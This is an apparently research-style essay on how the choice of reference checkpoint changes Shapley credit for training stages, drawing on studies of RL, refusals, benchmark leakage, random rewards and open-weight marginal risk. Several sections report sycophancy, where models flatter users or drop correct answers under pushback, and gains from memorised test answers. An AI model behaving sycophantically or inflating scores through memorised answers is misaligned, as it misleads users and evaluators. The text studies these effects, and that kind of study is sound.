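Reinforcement learning's share relative to a pretrained checkpoint also depends on the payoff. It could be about zero or clearly positive, depending on how many attempts the test allows. On problems within the range that pretraining had covered, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes, raising the success rate on a single attempt but not pass@128. On problems slightly beyond that range, training at the right difficulty raised pass@128 too, by up to 42%.

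Zhang and colleagues also found that, with the same total computing power, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. This suggests that an analyst should say whether the reference comes from before or after mid-training. But the 10.8% is not mid-training's Shapley contribution, because the researchers shortened reinforcement learning to make room for mid-training, whereas a Shapley calculation adds a stage and leaves the others unchanged.

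### Reasoning data in pretraining

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a Shapley table for full-sized models. The researchers pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One was trained without special reasoning data. For the other three, worked answers to questions in mathematics, science and programming made up 20% of the mixture. One model's answers came from a small high-quality collection, another's from a large diverse one, and the third's from both. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on the small collection and applied reinforcement learning to the first model and the one pretrained on both collections.

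The table below shows the scores for those two models. The upper rows give the published averages, and the lower rows average only the four benchmarks that the researchers used after every stage: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

| Average score | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
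|---|---|---|---|
| Published, no reasoning data in pretraining | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Published, both collections in pretraining | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |
| Four shared benchmarks, no reasoning data | 47.2 | 60.7 | 58.4 |
| Four shared benchmarks, both collections | 63.4 | 78.2 | 77.5 |

The published averages fall after fine-tuning because the researchers switched to harder benchmarks, not because the models got worse overall. Subtracting one published average from the next would therefore give fine-tuning a large and meaningless negative share. The switch also makes the benefit of early reasoning data appear to grow more in later stages than it does on the shared benchmarks. The published lead goes from 11.4 points to 21.0 and then 18.7, while the lead on the shared benchmarks goes from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 19.1.

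The four shared benchmarks provide every payoff for a game with two players, pretraining on reasoning data (R) and fine-tuning (F). The reference is the checkpoint pretrained without reasoning data. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so general text replaces the reasoning data when R is absent. The shares below are calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Neither | R only | F only | Both | R's share | F's share |
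|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.74 | 85.14 | 81.24 | 92.84 | +18.50 | +14.60 |
| MATH-500 | 34.60 | 59.60 | 69.90 | 90.85 | +22.98 | +33.28 |
| MMLU | 61.67 | 65.42 | 52.14 | 73.49 | +12.55 | −0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.59 | 43.56 | 39.45 | 55.54 | +13.53 | +9.42 |

For MMLU, fine-tuning's share is

$$\phi_F=\tfrac12(52.14-61.67)+\tfrac12(73.49-65.42)=-0.73.$$

If the analyst instead uses the checkpoint that has already seen the reasoning data, R becomes part of the reference and fine-tuning is the only player. Its share is the score with both R and fine-tuning minus the score with R only, which is +7.70 on GSM8K, +31.25 on MATH-500, +8.07 on MMLU and +11.98 on MMLU-Pro. The deployed model and the fine-tuning data are the same, and a developer could fairly call either checkpoint the base model. Yet fine-tuning's share on MMLU changes from slightly negative to clearly positive, while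 on GSM8K it falls by about half.

Each change is half the interaction between R and F, as the dividend formula implies. On MMLU the interaction is +17.60, because fine-tuning lowers one checkpoint's score by 9.53 points and raises the other's by 8.07. On GSM8K it is −13.80, because both stages improve the model's school mathematics and the second therefore adds less.

The absolute size of fine-tuning's share is less certain than these comparisons. The researchers tested the pretrained and fine-tuned models with different software, and on these benchmarks the prompts for pretrained models included several example questions. If these differences in testing added the same number of points to every fine-tuned model's score, F's share would rise by that number. R's share would not change, because it depends only on comparisons between models tested the same way. The difference between F's effects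 on the two checkpoints would not change either.

There is no score for an untrained network with or without fine-tuning, so these results can't show what share pretraining as a whole would get. They do allow a game with reinforcement learning (L) as a third player, provided it must come after fine-tuning. R can then join first, second or last, and all six feasible coalitions have published scores. On MMLU, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 52.14 to 41.10 without reasoning data in pretraining and from 73.49 to 72.91 with it. Averaging over the three allowed orders gives

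$$\phi_R=+18.97,\qquad \phi_F=-3.66,\qquad \phi_L=-4.07.$$

If the reasoning data are instead part of the reference, fine-tuning gets a credit of +8.07 and reinforcement learning gets −0.58. Most of the negative credit that reinforcement learning receives in the three-player game comes from a version of the model that the developer would not have released.

In this experiment, doubling the fine-tuning data did not make up for the reasoning data missing from pretraining. Akter and colleagues report that it raised the first model's average by 4.09 points, to 34.01, but the weakest of the three models with reasoning data in pretraining scored 37.33 with the ordinary amount of fine-tuning data.

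### Pretrained models that already refuse

Safety behaviour raises the same issue, because pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests before safety tuning. The 2024 blog post *Base LLMs refuse too* describes a test of three pretrained models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The pretrained models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the pretrained models were not refusing at random. The test counted a response as a refusal only if it opened with a standard phrase such as "I cannot", so it probably missed some refusals.

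With the pretrained models as the reference, chat tuning gets a share of 42 points. If the reference is instead an untrained network that refuses nothing, with or without chat tuning, pretraining's share is ½ × 48 + ½ × 90 = 69 points and chat tuning's is ½ × 0 + ½ × 42 = 21. Switching to the pretrained checkpoint therefore doubles chat tuning's credit for refusals and leaves out pretraining's larger share.

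One explanation is that web pages now contain many conversations with ChatGPT and similar assistants, and a model trained on them learns that assistants refuse certain requests. Qwen and Gemma were trained after ChatGPT's release, and their refusals often read like a chat model's. But LLaMA 1 was trained on older data and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were blunter, and it often replied that it didn't understand or couldn't help. A commenter on the post reports that Pythia 12B, also trained on older text, refused 13%.

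Leaked transcripts therefore probably explain the style of recent refusals and perhaps some of their frequency, but not why pretrained models refuse at all. People often write that they can't help with something, and a model may predict that an assistant would say the same, so the prompt matters a great deal. Pythia refused 100% of the harmful requests when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were claims of incompetence. So an analyst could report a reference refusal rate of 13% or 100% for the same weights, depending on the prompt.

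Developers can also deliberately build safe behaviour into a pretrained checkpoint. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that a standard pretrained model complied with 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for one whose pretraining included safety measures. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding regular reflection on safety to pretraining lowered a pretrained model's rate of harmful compliance from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in a variant with hints.

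A developer who does this will seem to achieve less in post-training. Suppose that later tuning brought both models from *Safety Pretraining* to a hypothetical rate of 5%. If each model's own pretrained checkpoint were the reference, post-training would be credited with −39 points for the standard model and −6 for the safer one. The second developer's safety work would look minor, even though the two finished products were equally safe on this measure.

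### Post-training material in the pretraining data

These examples make it harder to treat a pretrained checkpoint as a model from before instruction tuning. Commenters on the blog post point out that the Qwen2 technical report describes adding instruction data to pretraining and using earlier Qwen models to produce synthetic text. Those earlier models had themselves been post-trained. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which may also have changed how often the model refuses.

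Pretraining data can also contain the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked public base models on 20 benchmarks and found that some could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for those questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the models' ranking.

The effect of a leaked answer on the attribution depends on when the model starts to use it. If the pretrained checkpoint already gives the memorised answer, the reference score is too high and post-training gets too little credit. If the checkpoint has memorised the answer but gives it only after tuning has taught it to follow the test's format, tuning gets credit for solving a problem whose answer the model had already memorised. Removing the leaked questions from the test used to score every coalition avoids both errors.

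### When the checkpoint is not public

Outsiders can't use a pretrained checkpoint as the reference for models that a company offers only through its own interface. It is unclear how many developers of open-weight models also withhold their pretrained checkpoints, though some still publish them. Qin and colleagues, for example, cite the published base versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ERNIE-5.5-Flash.

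One substitute is the earliest checkpoint the developer has released, but using it can reverse the apparent effect of post-training. In Latif and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3, post-training as a whole lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 35.1 points. If the instruction-tuned model were the earliest available, an outsider would find that the remaining stages raised the rate by 0.9 points. That figure is correct for those stages, but it would be wrong to report it as the effect of all post-training.

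Researchers who want to know how a type of stage behaves in general can use fully open models instead. OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and SmolLM2 have public checkpoints from throughout pretraining, which let Mao and colleagues run the same training from many starting points. An outsider can repeat a tuning stage from several of these checkpoints and report how much the stage's share of the credit varies. The results would show how sensitive that type of stage is to its starting point, but not where a closed model's checkpoint lies in the range.

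## Another developer's model as the reference

An analyst might use another developer's model as the reference because the deployed model started from that model's weights. The other model might also stand in for a pretrained checkpoint that the deployed model's developer has not released, or represent what people could use if the deployed model did not exist.

Each reason for using another developer's model supports a different conclusion. If the deployed model started from the other model's weights, the shares measure what the second developer's stages changed. If the other model stands in for a missing checkpoint, the shares are estimates, and their accuracy depends on how closely it resembles that checkpoint. A comparison with what people already have measures how much a release adds, but it can't show which training stage produced a behaviour.

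### Models built on another developer's weights

The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 8B by post-training Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the Llama checkpoint is the true starting point.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, at each of the institute's training stages. In one test, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree with them about 50% of the time. The Llama checkpoint agreed 72.1% of the time. The rate rose to 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 92.0% after preference optimisation and 93.5% after reinforcement learning. Under the real training order, the three stages get +12.7, +7.2 and +1.5 points. About half of the final model's excess over 50% was already present in the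 Llama checkpoint, so none of the institute's stages gets credit for it.

Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started from the same checkpoint as Tülu 3, so the two developers' tuning can also be compared fairly. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) let models answer multiple-choice questions and then had the user suggest a wrong option. On the fifth of questions where each model had been most certain of its correct answer, Llama 3.1 Instruct switched to the user's option nearly every time, the Tülu 3 checkpoints between a third and three quarters of the time, and the pretrained checkpoint about half the time. Meta's tuning clearly made the model switch more often, while the effect of the Tülu 3 tuning depended on the stage.

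A model can also inherit behaviour from another developer's model through its training data. Yang and colleagues note that much of the fine-tuning data for the models in their study came from other developers' frontier models, which had been through preference training themselves. Even an analyst who uses the right weights as the reference would credit fine-tuning with whatever behaviour it copied from those frontier models.

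The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models give an indicative test for when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider under the EU's AI Act. The test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If it did, the company's duties cover only the modification, much as a Shapley calculation that starts from the original model gives shares only to the later stages. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. Providers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2, 2026.

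The legal test measures computing power, whereas a Shapley share measures a change in behaviour, so they can give very different results. A short fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals might have nearly all the Shapley share for harmful answers and still fall far below the legal threshold. Even a complete post-training pipeline can stay under it. Post-training the largest Olmo 3 model took about a fifth as long as all the training before it, although time is only a rough guide to computing power.

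### The dispute over sycophancy in base models

Using a stand-in is riskier, as an old dispute about sycophancy in long-obsolete models shows. The two sides disagreed about how a pretrained model behaves before tuning, which an analyst has to assume when the real base is missing.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the opinion test that Yang and colleagues later used. Their largest models, with 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user on more than 90% of questions about philosophy and about research on natural language processing (NLP). The rate was similar after any amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), including none. Perez and colleagues suggested that pretrained models learn to agree from online discussions among people with similar views.

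The writer nostalgebraist found this surprising, since a pretrained model has little basis for predicting that an unknown assistant will share the user's opinion. On the NLP questions, OpenAI's pretrained model davinci agreed with the user 49% of the time, and the newer code-davinci-002 agreed 57% of the time. The tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 agreed 95% and 93% of the time. In a more careful repeat in 2023, davinci agreed 53.7% of the time.

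The table shows post-training's share when it is the only player. It uses each base model as the reference for each developer's tuned model, and takes 90% as a round figure for both of Anthropic's models.

| Base model used as the reference | Share for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (95%) | Share for Anthropic's RLHF model (about 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's davinci (49%) | +46 | about +41 |
| OpenAI's code-davinci-002 (57%) | +38 | about +33 |
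| Anthropic's model before RLHF (about 90%) | about +5 | about 0 |

Someone who had only Anthropic's results would have concluded that post-training had almost nothing to do with sycophancy, while someone who had only OpenAI's would have attributed nearly all of the excess over 50% to it. Both could have been right about the models they had seen, but it would have been a mistake to apply one company's base rate to the other's model. OpenAI's documentation named code-davinci-002 as the base model for text-davinci-002, so +38 is the best figure for text-davinci-002. Even using davinci, an older base model from the same company, would have added 8 points.

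Several people looked for a flaw in the comparison. One suspicion was that the reference, Anthropic's model "before RLHF", had been lightly tuned with context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if its prompt always began with examples of a helpful assistant. Anthropic had used this method elsewhere, but Perez replied that the study had not. Nostalgebraist also tried counting how often the agreeable answer was the more likely one, instead of averaging its probability, and the results hardly changed. Ending the prompt with Anthropic's wording moved davinci from 53.7% to 56.7%, a small change next to a gap of around 40 points.

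The remaining explanation is that the two companies' pretrained models really differed. Outsiders could not check this, because neither company had published its training data.

### What later studies of base models found

Researchers can now run the same test on open models whose checkpoints have a known history. Yang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B. All three pretrained checkpoints agreed with the user's opinion 71% to 72% of the time, about halfway between the two sides' figures in the old dispute.

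They also ran SycEval, a test in which the model answers a mathematical or medical question and the user then objects. The score is the fraction of cases in which the model drops a correct answer for a wrong one. The table gives post-training's share relative to each model's own base, then the shares an analyst would get by substituting the other two bases' scores.

| Test | Model | Base (%) | Final (%) | Share with its own base | Shares with the other two bases |
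|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.7 | +20.3 | +20.1, +19.6 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 93.5 | +21.9 | +22.1, +21.4 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 93.5 | +21.4 | +22.1, +21.9 |
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 42.6 | −23.3 | −35.8, −16.4 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 67.9 | −10.5 | +2.0, +8.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 45.7 | −13.3 | −20.2, −32.7 |

Using another developer's model as the reference would have been harmless on the opinion test, but it would have changed the sign of post-training's share for Olmo 3 on SycEval. An analyst couldn't have predicted this from the similar opinion scores, so validating a substitute reference on one measure doesn't justify using it for another.

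The table also shows that post-training raises one kind of sycophancy and lowers another in all three models. Part of the fall on SycEval may occur because pretrained models are hard to test in conversation. Yang and colleagues had to filter out malformed answers, which were more common before post-training. The result also depends on the type of pressure. In SycEval, a language model invents evidence for a wrong answer, and some of the objections cite it. Yao and colleagues instead had the user say only that the answer didn't seem right. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, which is Tülu 3's base, then gave up at most 20% of its correct answers at any level of certainty. Every post-trained descendant gave up more, so post-training gets a positive share under this measure.

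Yao and colleagues conclude from 13 checkpoints in five model lineages that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. Deferring to a claim in the prompt is already present in pretrained models, which give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Giving way when a user objects to an answer mostly comes from post-training. This difference explains why studies of different behaviours placed the origin of sycophancy at different stages. It can't settle the older dispute between Anthropic and nostalgebraist, because they measured the same behaviour with the same questions.

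Their work also shows how a payoff can hide a stage's effect. They measured how much a user's suggestion reduced the model's preference for its own answer, on a logarithmic scale, and separately how strong that preference was before the suggestion. Post-training made the preference about two to twenty times stronger. A post-trained model could therefore change its answer less often than its base even if the suggestion influenced both equally. If the payoff is the rate of changed answers, post-training gets credit for reducing the user's influence when it has only made the model more certain of its answer.

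Evidence from the internals of one model suggests that post-training builds on what the model learned in pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry a stated opinion in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads already had an effect in the pretrained model, but it was less than half as large.

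*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) offers the best clue to why pretrained models differ. Huang and Cai followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story and a verdict they had written in the assistant's name, then measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark.

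In Olmo 3 7B, this excess jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint. Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, had an excess of only 0.10 at the end of pretraining, which rose to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.30 in the final model. Post-training's share for Apertus is therefore +0.20 with its own base as the reference, but it would be −0.24 with Olmo 3's base, which scored 0.54. Differences like these could have produced the disagreement between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, although nobody has shown that they did.

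A stand-in is an even worse guide to which questions a model will yield on. Huang and Cai used other checkpoints to predict this for Tülu 3 8B, after allowing for verdicts that the model abandoned without any pressure. Using its own checkpoint after preference optimisation removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a sibling, a model tuned differently from the same Llama base, removed 19%. An outsider who lacks a developer's intermediate checkpoint might use such a sibling instead, since it shares the pretraining and may have a similar average score. That could be good enough to estimate a stage's total share. But if the payoff covers only a narrow set of questions, the sibling's score on them may be far from that of the missing checkpoint.

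### Random rewards on models from different developers

The sycophancy studies compare scores. If an analyst instead reruns a training stage starting from another developer's model, the stage itself may have a different effect.

In an extreme example, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model from Alibaba, deciding the reward for each answer by coin toss. The model's accuracy on the competition problems of MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points.

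The same random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse. If random-reward training is the only player, its share is +21.4 points relative to the Qwen model and around zero or negative relative to the others. Someone who had access only to the trained Qwen model and reran the stage from Llama would conclude that the stage does nothing useful.

Score substitution fails in the opposite direction, by giving training too much credit. The pretrained OLMo 2 7B scored 9.0% on the same test. If that score replaced Qwen's 49.4%, random rewards would get credit for 61.8 points, most of which Qwen had before the training began.

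Even Qwen's own starting score is open to question. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains from reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting alone achieves. Shao and colleagues' results support this concern. When they made the untrained model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, it scored 64.4%. If that were the reference score and the trained model still scored 70.8%, random-reward training would be credited with 6.4 points instead of 21.4. The same opening sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so a prompt that works well for one reference model can lower another's score.

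### Why random rewards help some models

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the gains. They matter for attribution because they imply different things about what the reference model already contained.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to habits from pretraining. Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code, and it was right more often when it did. Training with random rewards raised the proportion to more than 90%. They trace this to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but one of 0.010 can rise only to 0.012, so the tokens the model already favors can gain more. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model.

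Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They argue that a model's strength on the training problems decides whether it gains. A stronger Llama model, which its developer had trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, improved under random rewards, whereas the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve to the same extent. (Shao and colleagues did see the small Qwen model gain, but slowly.)

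Their mathematical argument concerns the signal that random rewards destroy. Suppose a model makes *G* attempts at a problem and *n<sub>c</sub>* of them are correct. GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, so accurate rewards would give the correct attempts a combined signal of

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

Random rewards lose all of this on average. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are, so a strong model loses less. But the average remaining signal is zero in both cases, so the formula seems better at explaining why strong models train more steadily than why they improve.

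A third group of studies blames contamination, because Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) built new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them, but random rewards gave at best small, unstable gains. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the model. As training with wrong rewards went on, Qwen predicted the answers to MATH-500 problems better and the text as a whole worse. They could raise or lower its performance on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons. They found no sign of such memorisation in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B.

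Chen and colleagues consider their Llama result evidence that contamination did not cause the gains. However, they also describe that model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. The result shows that the gains are not confined to Qwen, but it doesn't rule out memorisation.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards in *Checking the Checkers* and reported that the question was still open in late 2026. The rival experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so their results are hard to compare. Mao and colleagues add that the earlier accounts don't explain why two checkpoints of OLMo 2 responded differently to the same answers and random rewards.

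Contamination would be the most damaging explanation for an analyst. If contamination explains the gain on MATH-500, the gain comes from answers the model stored during pretraining and would largely disappear on an uncontaminated test. If Shao and colleagues are right, the training made the model use a helpful method more often, and the gain might carry over to similar new problems. In either case, the gain depends on something in the starting model that another developer's model may lack.

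The problem extends beyond random rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct training labels with the models' own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were wrong, whereas Llama models tended to learn the wrong answers and did worse on new problems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. An outsider who takes a typical effect of reinforcement learning from this literature is therefore, in practice, using Qwen as the reference.

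### What users could have had anyway

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights may care less about where a dangerous ability came from than about whether the release would make it more widely available. The risk added by the release is called marginal risk, and the natural reference for measuring it is the best model people can already get.

OpenAI made this comparison before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks, then compared the fine-tuned model with other developers' open-weight models. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance the frontier.

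A comparison like this needs only two scores, not a Shapley value. An analyst who also wants to divide the difference among stages has to define the payoffs carefully. In the invented game used earlier, the deployed model usefully answers 5% of harmful requests and another developer's model answers 90%. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives −0.85, which would wrongly imply that releasing the safer model reduces the harmful help available. The release changes nothing for people who want harmful help, because they will use the permissive model, which is still available.

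A better payoff for marginal risk is the help available from whichever model is more permissive. If *r* is the score of the existing model, the payoff of a coalition *T* becomes

$$w(T)=\max\{r,\;v(T)\}.$$

With *r* = 0.90, every coalition in the invented game has a payoff of 0.90 and every stage gets zero. If the best existing model instead answers only 30% of harmful requests, pretraining and instruction tuning without safety tuning still have a payoff of 0.80, and every other coalition has 0.30. The shares are +0.083 for pretraining, +0.083 for instruction tuning and −0.167 for safety tuning. They add up to zero because the released model adds nothing to what people could already get. Safety tuning still receives credit because without it the release would have raised the available help from 0.30 to 0.80.

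This formula assumes that users pick one model and stay with it. Two models that each answer 30% of harmful requests may answer different ones, and a user who tries both could get help with up to 60%. Taking the larger result for each request before averaging would account for this.

The analyst also needs to put equal effort into both models. If the analyst fine-tunes the deployed model for a harmful task but tests the existing model as its developer released it, the difference includes the effect of the fine-tuning, which someone with bad intentions could apply to either model.

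The result also depends on when it is measured. When another developer publishes a stronger open model, the marginal risk of the first one falls even though the model itself has not changed. Each release in a series can also look harmless while their combined effect grows. If ten developers in turn publish a model that scores 3 points above the best one available, each can truthfully report a marginal increase of 3 points, but together they have raised the available capability by 30 points. A fixed reference, such as the best open model at the start of the series, would show the whole increase.

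## Coalitions with only some stages removed

Coalitions other than the empty one also lack stages. In the invented game, the coalition of pretraining and safety tuning, without instruction tuning, has a payoff of 0.10. But the developer ran safety tuning on a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so to score this coalition, an analyst has to decide what happens between pretraining and safety tuning.

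The simplest option is to skip instruction tuning and run safety tuning on the pretrained checkpoint. The analyst can also substitute a standard public recipe, or try several recipes and average the scores. The table uses invented payoffs for two public recipes, and its last column subtracts each one from the deployed model's payoff of 0.05.

| What replaces the developer's instruction tuning | Payoff | Effect of the developer's instruction tuning |
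|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| recipe A | 0.02 | +0.03 |
| recipe B | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| average of A and B | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Skipping measures the effect of having an instruction-tuning stage at all. Substitution compares the developer's version of the stage with a particular alternative. If the developer had used recipe A unchanged, the stage's effect relative to recipe A would be zero, even if all of the model's ability to follow instructions came from that stage. Averaging compares the developer's version with typical practice, if the recipes are typical.

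### Skipping a stage

In their experiments on political opinions, Liu and colleagues compared models that skipped DPO, going straight from fine-tuning to GRPO, with models that had a round of DPO on balanced data in between. They measured agreement with each party and amplification, which is how much further a model's agreement score lies from 0.5 than the mixture in its training data. For example, a model that scores 0.85 after training on 70% Democratic answers has an amplification of 15 points.

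| Starting model | Amplification without DPO | Amplification with DPO | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 0.2 | −11.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.1 | 4.0 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.9 | 6.1 | +4.2 |

The same DPO stage reduced the final model's amplification for two starting models and increased it for the third. For each model, the effect had the same sign on questions that divide people by education and on questions that divide them by religion.

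For Llama, the balanced DPO stage hardly changed the agreement score. Its main effect was on what the model learned from GRPO afterwards, and comparing only the checkpoints before and after DPO would have missed this. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model more confident, so the answers that GRPO compares are more alike and the model learns less from them. That would explain the results for Llama and OLMo, but not the increase for Qwen.

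Skipping a stage doesn't work if later stages depend on it. Liu and colleagues never left out the first round of fine-tuning, because it taught the models to answer with an option number, which DPO, GRPO and the test all required.

### Substituting one recipe or several

*It's All Training* (2026) handles a similar problem by adding a substitute stage. It compares a model pretrained on synthetic text, which already contained instructions and answer formats, with two models of the same size pretrained on Wikipedia and on educational documents. Neither of these two could give valid multiple-choice answers, so the researchers tuned both on about 100,000 public conversations and 40,000 practice questions, which added only about 0.2% to their training compute. The synthetic-text model then led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. Without the tuning, the lead would also have reflected the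 other models' failure to use the right format. The comparison is between synthetic pretraining and ordinary pretraining plus a short round of tuning, and a longer round might have changed the result.

A standard recipe may suit some models better than others. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applies the Allen Institute's published fine-tuning and DPO recipe to many base models. The institute built the preference pairs around the answers of its own fine-tuned model, so every other model learns from comparisons between answers it might never have given.

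Giving every model the same extra stage can also make comparisons fairer. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked differently on two related mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, but that the rankings agreed much more after each model had a short round of training on the task. Some of the original disagreement probably came from how familiar each model was with that type of question. In a stage game, ending every coalition with the same short round of training would reduce the credit that stages get for teaching the format of a test.

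Using several substitutes is one way to check whether the choice matters. *Puro-2B* (2026) tests whether an advantage in the base model lasts after fine-tuning. It applies the same fine-tuning procedure to checkpoints from two pretraining recipes and repeats the comparison with three sets of fine-tuning data.

An analyst who wants to average over training recipes could follow *HyperSHAP* (2025), which uses Shapley values to explain how a learning algorithm's settings affect its performance. A setting absent from a coalition takes its default value. In an extended version, the defaults come from a probability distribution and the payoff is an average over them. The analyst would have to decide how much weight each recipe gets.

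### Estimating a skipped stage's effect from one run

Skipping a stage means rerunning every stage after it. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this by estimating the result from a record of the original run. Written as a formula, their counterfactual effect of a stage *S* is

$$\tau_S=\gamma(x,\theta_K)-\gamma(x,\theta_K^{-S}).$$

Here θ<sub>*K*</sub> stands for the model's weights after all *K* updates, and θ<sub>*K*</sub><sup>−*S*</sup> for the weights it would have had without the updates in *S*. The function γ scores the model on an example *x*. In the experiments, γ is the log-probability of the correct label, so a positive effect means the stage helped.

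The estimate starts with how much each update in the stage changed the weights and the optimiser's momentum, a running sum of recent gradients. It then follows that change through the rest of training, where a small change in the weights alters each later gradient and therefore each later update. Close to the actual run, this process is roughly linear, so each later update multiplies the change by a matrix that depends on the learning rate, the momentum coefficient, the weight decay and the curvature of the loss.

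With a single weight and no momentum or weight decay, the matrix is the number 1 − η*h*, where η is the learning rate and *h* is the curvature. If η*h* is 0.01, about 37% of a shift remains after 100 further updates. If η*h* is −0.01, the shift grows to 2.7 times its size. Later training can therefore shrink or magnify an early stage's effect.

Let *E<sub>t</sub>* be the estimated shift in the final weights due to update *t*. The estimated effect of the stage is the sum

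$$\hat\tau_S=\sum_{t\in S}\nabla_\theta\gamma(x,\theta_K)\cdot E_t.$$

The shifts do not depend on the test example, so the analyst computes them once and reuses them for any number of examples.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

To test the estimates, Zhang and colleagues trained models in three stages, saved a checkpoint at each boundary, and then removed one stage at a time. The next stage started from the checkpoint before the removed stage, with the same data and settings but a reset momentum and learning-rate schedule. This is what would happen if a developer had never planned the removed stage and had run the next one as a separate job.

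The reset also prevents the last gradients of one stage from moving the model during the next. With a momentum of 0.9, a gradient produces only a tenth of its total movement in its own update and the rest in later updates.

The table shows how well the estimated effects correlated with the retrained ones across test examples.

| Task | Starting model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
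| CelebA: blonde hair in photographs | ResNet-18, pretrained on images | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Gemma 3, a pretrained language model | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays: enlarged hearts | DenseNet-121, pretrained on images | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The three CivilComments stages used comments that mentioned a religious, a racial and a gender identity. The X-ray stages used images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

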